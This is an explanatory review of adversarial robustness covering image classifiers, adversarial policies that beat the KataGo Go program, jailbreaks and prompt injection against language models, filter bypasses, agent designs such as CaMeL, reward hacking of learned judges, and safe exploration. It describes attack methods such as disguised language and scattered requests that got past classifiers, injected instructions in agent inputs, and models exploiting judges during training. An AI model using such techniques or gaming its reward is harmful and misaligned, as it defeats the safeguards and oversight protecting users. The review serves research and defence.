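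With the network and data fixed, developers mostly trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. In a comparison in *Robust Alignment* (2026), two established methods used to train the same small network scored 81.1% clean and 50.1% robust, and 81.9% clean and 49.4% robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a method that raised robust accuracy by 5 points on one network, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Over a longer period, both scores have risen. Mądry's 2017 model scored 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust, well below the current leader on both. The size of the trade-off is therefore not fixed, but nobody has eliminated it on the harder tests.

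### Would more computing power solve it?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with size. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted the loss to a formula. For images of perfect quality, it is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E$$

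where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The constant $E$ remains however large they get, and here it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

They used the formula to choose an efficient combination of network and data, and the resulting model set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The best model now on the leaderboard scores less than two points higher. According to the formula, reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times more computation than their largest training runs used, so even a small error in the fitted curve could greatly change the estimate. The estimate also assumes that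 training methods do not improve.

The 90% ceiling may be partly due to the test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record model. They judged 727 invalid because the images no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

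The match is suggestive, but three raters from the team are too few to establish a human limit. The attacks also targeted the network, so attacks aimed at people might lower the human score. Still, an $L_\infty$ limit can clearly permit unfair changes. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into uniform grey. At 8/255, invalid images account for only some of the record model's errors. Removing them raises its score from 73.7% to 79.5%, and people could still recognise the other 1,902 images that fooled it.

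### Protection against a different attacker

All these scores depend on the threat model. Mądry's network kept 45.8% accuracy against an attacker who had its weights, 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it came from an ordinary version of the network. A developer who tested only the last case would think the network was almost fully protected.

The kind of change matters as well. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ change of about 1.74, and turning a single pixel from black to white produces almost the same, 1.73. Training under the $L_\infty$ limit includes only the first kind of change, so it does little to train the network to resist the second.

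*MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defences against nine kinds of attack, including colour shifts, small movements of pixels and distortions based on image compression. It ranks average and worst-case performance separately because a good average can hide a complete failure against one attack. Talluri reports that the benchmark tested 16 models at 20 attack strengths, and that in the worst case they performed worse than random guessing.

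## Can game-playing agents and language models withstand an adversary?

In a game, an attacker can exploit a system without editing its inputs directly, by playing against it and using legal moves to create situations that it handles badly. Researchers call a strategy designed to do this an adversarial policy, and the "foe" in the gridworlds followed a simple one. Language models face a similar threat from anyone who can add text to their input. Nobody has made either kind of system fully secure, though the best language-model defences of 2026 make successful attacks much rarer.

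### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program that learned by playing against itself, is much stronger than the best humans. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

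In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but did not use its weights or gradients. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won.

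The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, using 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. In what they call a cyclic attack, the adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program played without search. Against the original program with 4,096 visits per move, enough to beat the best humans, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. With 10 million visits, which take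 over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by exploitability. If the players swap colours so that neither has an advantage, perfect play wins at least half the games, and the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

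$$E(\pi)=\max_\alpha P(\alpha\text{ beats }\pi)-\tfrac12$$

where $\alpha$ is any opposing strategy. A win rate of 97.3% shows that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.47. The adversary is a poor Go player in general, and even human amateurs beat it. Its wins come from one blind spot.

Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's blind spot. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the research team beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

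### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo remained vulnerable to the ring attack after its developer trained it to resist, even though Go should be an easy setting for building a robust system. An attacker has few legal moves, good play already means resisting an opponent, and a person can explain to a novice how to avoid the attack. In December 2022, the developer began using positions where the attack was under way as the starting point for 0.08% of the program's practice games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

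Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two more. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

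| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offer of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last of the nine adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

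The defences did make attacks harder. The 65% win rate in the second row falls to 27% when KataGo uses 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR AI, a nonprofit research group whose staff took part in both studies. The new adversary in the fourth row needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power to reach 81%, but won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits.

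In the nine-round experiment, each defender quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time. The next adversary then found another version of the ring that a human player would consider only slightly different. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender against them, so covering every version this way would take a lot of computation.

The transformer's defeat suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never lose a game by misjudging a ring of stones.

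Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a better result by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. Their mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. Because these were existing games, the result is evidence that the network recognises known rings better, but it doesn't show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

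### Attacks written in text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, which makes two kinds of attack possible. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer prohibits, such as giving detailed help with a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, somebody else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's wishes. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might instead forward private messages to a stranger.

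Researchers can limit an attack on an image to eight brightness steps per pixel value, but they have no agreed measure of a "small" change to text. The number of changed words is a poor measure, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Often an attack also has no original text to stay close to, since a page with a planted instruction does not need to resemble any other page.

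The permitted set $A(x)$ therefore contains any text the attacker can get into the model's input. Researchers have to define the threat model in other terms, such as where the attacker can place text, what the attacker knows about the defence, how many attempts are allowed and what counts as success. A certified radius is also undefined without a distance between texts.

Attackers may put a prohibited request in a fictional story, disguise it, or split it into pieces that look harmless. Injected text may imitate a message from someone with authority over the model, or present a harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task.

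### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used four families of adaptive attack:

- Gradient methods estimate which changes to the text would help the attack.
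- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks and rewards it for the ones that work.
- Search keeps the most successful attacks so far and asks a language model for variations on them.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest, rely on their own ideas.

For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
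|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test for injected instructions | Data Sentinel | 100% |
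| Hidden test for injected instructions | MELON | 95% |

Spotlighting marks text by its source, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defenses. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%.

The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model still tries to take the same actions. The search attack succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked and 76% of the time when the attacker did not, so secrecy gave little protection.

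People were still better attackers than programs. The search method succeeded in 69% of a selected group of tests, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. A defence that resists automated attacks may therefore fail against people.

These figures do not measure the resources a real attack would need, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large amount of computing power. When they attacked the filters, they also gave the search method each filter's confidence score, which a company could keep hidden. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

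### Why fixed test sets mislead

Let $s(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against a defended model. A fixed test measures the average over a list $L$ of known attacks, but an attacker can choose the best attack from the whole permitted set $A$:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{a\in L}s(a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{a\in A}s(a)$$

Suppose a filter stops 990 of 1,000 known attacks, so the attack success rate is 1%. Anyone who finds one of the other ten can use it repeatedly, and the rate doesn't measure how well the filter stops attacks that nobody has written yet.

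The list also gets easier over time, because its attacks worked against older models and developers have since trained newer models and filters on similar examples. A good score may show only that the defence works against that style of attack, much as gradient masking made image classifiers look robust to attacks that followed the gradient. KataGo's repair looked complete until someone retrained the adversary. Even a strong adaptive test gives only an upper limit on robustness, as it does for image classifiers.

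### Classifiers trained on a written policy

Anthropic has continued to develop filters despite these results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which developers write a policy, called a constitution, that defines harmful and permitted content. They use it to generate many examples for training two classifiers. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as the model writes it. When the policy changes, the developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

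Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around this system. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. But disguise makes the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

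The fix was a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It worked better but used more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put a first check in front of it that uses less. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model has already computed while writing. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

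They paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a "serious break" is a method that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Attempts | Serious breaks | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
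| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version. The one serious break took 30 hours to find, and no method got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

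The reduction in cost is much better established than the improvement in security over the earlier versions. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks. If we treat the attempts as independent, the single break observed is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, a range that includes 3.7. Experts outside the paid programme also found methods that worked against the third system on most questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

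These results are consistent with the failure of the filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of those filters were small classifiers that had to recognise injected instructions, many of which look like ordinary office messages. Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject, and an attacker has to get a long, detailed answer past them. But Nasr and colleagues did not test Anthropic's system, and a paid contest tests a system differently from an automated attack with a large computing budget.

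People may also disagree about whether a jailbreak has succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

Separate safeguards also let a developer vary the level of protection by user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

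### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Another approach accepts that a model may be fooled and limits what happens next. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that use tools, works like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the tools, but no untrusted material. It writes a short program that fixes which actions the agent may take.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted material and does jobs such as summarising it.
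3. The program passes the second model's output along without showing it to the planner.
4. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from, and can refuse to send private data to the wrong person.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some job applications and send the summary to Julie. An instruction hidden in one of the applications can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step that emails the applications to somebody else, because the planner has already written the steps.

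Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this guarantee can fail when agents work together. One agent may put the summary into a message to another agent, whose planner treats the whole message, including the hidden instruction, as a trusted request from its user. They proved that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents that has a tool returning untrusted data and lets the agents pass results to one another freely. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

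In tests of five models on 949 injection attempts per setting, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable of the five, the rates were 36.1%, 0.5% and 0.0%.

The score of zero is weak evidence on its own, because the test used fixed attacks adapted from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had also looked secure, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.0% without any protection. The design is a better reason for confidence, because an injection cannot affect a planner that never receives it, whatever its wording.

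This protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 workplace tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 13.4 points with CaMeL and less than one more with multi-CaMeL, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve.

An attacker can still put false information in the summary, or influence which of the planned steps the program takes. The design also does not fit requests that require the agent to follow untrusted text, such as carrying out the tasks listed in an email. Separating the user's instructions from other text does not protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

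### Making attacks expensive

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A more modest aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker spends $c/p$ per success on average. Reducing $p$ from 5% to 0.05% makes each success a hundred times as expensive.

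Anthropic's 2026 system cards give success rates for prompt injection in several settings. The figures in the table come from reports on those cards by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for adaptive attacks on coding, and The Decoder for the last three rows.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
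| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The same | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
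| Claude Opus 5 (July) | The same | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Models are clearly becoming safer, but a single score for each would hide large differences between settings. In February, the same model was never fooled in one setting but was usually fooled in another.

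The number of attempts matters as much as the setting. If each attempt on the graphical interface had independently succeeded 17.8% of the time, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have worked. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that every attempt failed in some scenarios while early attempts succeeded in others. A test that allowed only one attempt would have greatly understated the risk from a persistent attacker.

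No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Making each attempt harder works best against jailbreaks, because a company can close an account after repeated suspicious requests. But somebody who finds a working method can publish it, and other people can then use it with almost no effort until the company blocks it. Prompt injection is harder to deter this way. Planting a web page takes the attacker the same work whether ten agents read it or a million, and if the page fooled 0.1% of a million agents, the attack would succeed 1,000 times.

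### Will a system in training exploit its judge?

So far the attackers have been people, or programs that people trained to attack. FAR AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the usual methods of aligning AI systems also make the system in training an attacker.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a language model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. This learned judge then scores far more answers than people could, and training adjusts the language model to score well:

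$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the judge's score for an answer $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the language model before this stage. The KL term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the new model for moving far from $\pi_0$. If the judge gives some bad answers high scores, training rewards the model for finding them. This search for high scores has the same effect as an attack on the judge, even if the model does not intend one.

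Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because the automatic judges that score attacks are themselves open to reward hacking.

FAR AI rated the risk of exploitation as high when a system trains against a learned judge, including when AI systems help people judge other AI systems. It rated the risk lower for systems trained to imitate human examples, since imitation does little to reward fooling anyone. It estimated a 20% chance that somebody will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that this will happen afterward, and a 35% chance that it never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Because FAR AI expected slow progress on robustness, it was more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when the judge has weaknesses.

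A published reply argues that the judge does not need to be robust in this sense, because it has to be accurate only about the kinds of answer the language model currently gives, not about every possible answer. When the model finds answers that the judge overrates, those answers appear in the next batch that people rate. People mark them down, the developers update the judge, and training continues. On this view, the problem with a weak judge is sample efficiency, because developers need more human ratings for the same result. Sample efficiency has tended to improve as models get larger.

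FAR AI's side accepts much of this, but expects the number of ratings to matter. A modest number may be enough if the judge learns a general lesson from each correction, but the number could become impractical if people have to correct almost every weakness separately, especially when developers want a model to learn skills that people do not have. Training might also reward harmful behaviour before anyone notices it, and later corrections might teach the model to hide that behaviour instead of removing it. The reply is that most such errors would probably just produce useless answers, which companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix early.

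The Go experiments support part of each argument. After nine rounds of correction, a new adversary could still find weaknesses in the defender, so repeated feedback does not necessarily produce a robust judge. But the Go program faced new opponents after its training ended. A judge used only in training faces one language model, and people can keep correcting the judge as that model changes. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for ordinary training when people can recognise a bad answer and give fresh ratings often enough.

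This argument is less convincing where people cannot tell that an answer is bad, because their ratings would pass the mistake on to the judge. It also doesn't cover judges that stay in use after training, such as the classifiers that screen a model's answers for weapons information, because new attackers can keep trying to fool them.

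## Why does learning by trial and error cause harm, and do cost limits prevent it?

A reinforcement learning agent can do damage even without an adversary, because it has to explore. If it only repeated the best action it had found so far, it might never discover a better one. Exploration rarely does harm in a simulator, where agents have had most of their successes. But human behaviour is hard to simulate, so Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected more training to move into the real world, where a bad experiment can hurt somebody.

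### A walk along a cliff

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps along the edge of a cliff. At each step it can go forward, go back, move away from the edge or step off it. It explores in a common and simple way. 90% of the time it takes the action it currently considers best, and 10% of the time it picks one of the four at random. Each step therefore carries a 2.5% chance of stepping off, and the chance of falling at some point is

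$$1-\left(1-0.1\times\tfrac14\right)^{20}=1-0.975^{20}\approx0.40$$

The agent falls on about 40% of its walks even if its learned policy never steps off. If it makes random moves only 1% of the time, it still falls on about 5% of walks, or 49 in 1,000, and it explores a tenth as often.

Walking one row further from the edge would help more. The agent would then fall only if it made two wrong moves in a row, which happens on only about 1% of walks if it returns to its row straight after a single wrong move. An agent that takes its own random moves into account, like the one that learned to avoid the whisky, would learn to prefer this route. But an agent that starts with no knowledge of cliffs has to fall to learn where the edge is.

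### Putting the harm in a separate signal

Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward for each harmful act, but the right size for the penalty is hard to know. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, it ignored the boundary and incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

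A constrained Markov decision process lets developers state the acceptable amount of harm directly. It keeps the cost $c$ separate from the reward $r$ and sets a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards and costs count less. For the cleaning robot, $c$ could be 1 whenever the wet mop touches a socket and 0 otherwise. In island navigation, the cost could similarly be based on the distance to water.

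The limit applies to average cost, so a policy can meet it and still cause a rare disaster. Suppose one policy causes a cost of 1 in every episode, while another causes no cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the remaining 1%. Both average 1 per episode, so both meet a limit of 1. If a cost of 1 is a scratched table and a cost of 100 is a fire, few owners would consider the two policies equally safe.

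Risk-sensitive objectives treat the two policies differently. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level. Conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_u\,du$$

where $q_u$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes exceeds. For the worst 5% of episodes, it is 1 for the steady policy and 20 for the one that occasionally starts a fire, so a limit of 1 now rules out the second policy. A chance constraint would also rule it out, but would treat a cost of 100 and a cost of 10,000 alike if both were above the chosen level.

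Both measures depend on events that an agent seldom sees. A policy that starts a fire in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of getting through 100 episodes without one. If that happens, an agent relying on those episodes alone would estimate its risk of fire as zero. Risk-sensitive objectives better describe what people want from a policy, but they don't let an agent learn about the risk of fire without starting fires.

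### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to train an agent under a cost limit is the Lagrangian method. It turns the limit into a penalty whose weight $\lambda$, called the multiplier, changes during training:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of episodes and measure its average reward and cost.
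2. Adjust the policy to increase its reward minus $\lambda_k$ times its cost.
3. Compare the measured cost with the limit and update the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

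Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at zero. If the first three batches of episodes have average costs of 75, 65 and 45, the multiplier rises to 0.5, then 0.9, then 1.1. A multiplier that starts at zero can rise only after the cost has exceeded the limit, so the agent broke the limit in all three batches before the penalty became this large.

The multiplier is also at its highest just as the cost gets back down to 25. If 1.1 is more than the agent needs to stay at the limit, the cost keeps falling, the multiplier shrinks, and the cost may then climb past the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this cycle with control theory. The multiplier adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and this tends to overshoot and oscillate when used alone. Proofs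 that the method eventually reaches a safe policy require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent can go through many unsafe policies first.

Starting with a high multiplier only partly solves the problem. Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 on their simplest tasks, and the agents obeyed the limit but could earn much less reward. The multiplier also falls while the agent behaves safely, so it can be too low when the agent learns something new. On the circle task, the four-legged robot roughly obeyed the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could.

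Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier, one that responds to the current excess and one that responds to how quickly the cost is rising:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\partial_k\big)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I_k$ is the running total of these differences, $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, and the three $K$s are weights. Setting the penalty this way damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. The $\partial_k$ term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit, but it still responds to harm the agent has already done. A newer variant, *CSPO* (2026), guarantees that violations will shrink once the cost has exceeded the limit by a certain amount, so its guarantee also takes effect only after a violation.

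### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to predict a violation before it happens. It considers only new policies close to the current one, and among those it looks for the best one whose predicted cost is within the limit:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

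The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ measures how much more reward an action brings than the current policy would on average in the same situation, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ does the same for cost. The algorithm estimates both from episodes already run with the current policy. These estimates are reliable only for similar policies, so the last condition limits the size of the policy change to $\delta$.

If an update satisfies these conditions exactly, the new policy's cost obeys

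$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any situation. This is a real guarantee about learning, but a loose one. With common settings of $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were 0.1, the cost could exceed the limit by 140.

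The algorithm also has to approximate the conditions, so it sometimes produces a policy that exceeds the limit. If no small change would bring the cost back within the limit, the next update only reduces the cost, without regard to reward. In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit through most of training, while the Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little.

### Safety Gym

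That advantage disappeared on harder tasks. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for comparing such methods, with the stated aim of developing algorithms that are safe even while learning. Three kinds of robot had to reach a target, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changed at random in every episode, so a robot could not memorise a safe route. Eighteen of the environments assigned costs to unsafe steps, and Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

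The table gives results averaged over the 18 environments, relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. TRPO is an older algorithm in the same family.

| Method | Reward | Excess over the limit at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
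| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's failure on approximation errors and inferred that their tasks were harder than the 2017 ones. They had also left out the original method's learned predictor of danger, which provided a safety margin, though Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO nearly met its limits without the predictor. The Lagrangian methods were much safer but lost two-thirds or more of the reward, and the four-legged robot earned almost nothing with them.

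The last column counts every unsafe step from the start of training. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so one that met the limit of 25 exactly throughout would still have taken 250,000 unsafe steps.

According to Ray and colleagues, standard algorithms that learn without a model of the world or a store of past experience face a basic obstacle, because such agents "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

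### What final scores leave out

Seven years later, agents that meet the limit at the end of training still break it earlier on. In *CRAX* (June 2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues introduced a much faster simulator and used it to train agents for 500 million steps per run, with ten runs for each method and task. Their benchmark has eight tasks with three levels of difficulty, and the limit is again 25 per episode.

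On the easiest level of the Humanoid Velocity task, a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it exceeds a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues examined the training of four methods in detail. P3O increases a penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit. FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), computes the best policy update that meets the limit and then fits the network to it.

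| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Exceeded the limit during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPO with the Stooke multiplier | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four methods finished within the limit, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, and it barely learned the task. A robot that can hardly walk is unlikely to exceed a speed limit, so this result is weak evidence that FOCOPS makes learning safe. Two other methods in the benchmark finished above the limit, with costs of 29 and 480.

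To compare harm during training, Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the average cost of an episode after $t$ steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 1 means the cost exceeded the limit by 25 on average over training. An agent would score exactly 1 if its cost were 275 for the first tenth of training and within the limit afterwards. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O scored more than 1.

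Cumulative violation excludes harm below the limit, so an agent with a cost of 24 in every episode scores zero. Safety Gym's cost rate would count that harm. Both measures are averages over training, so a dangerous start can look mild if training is long enough.

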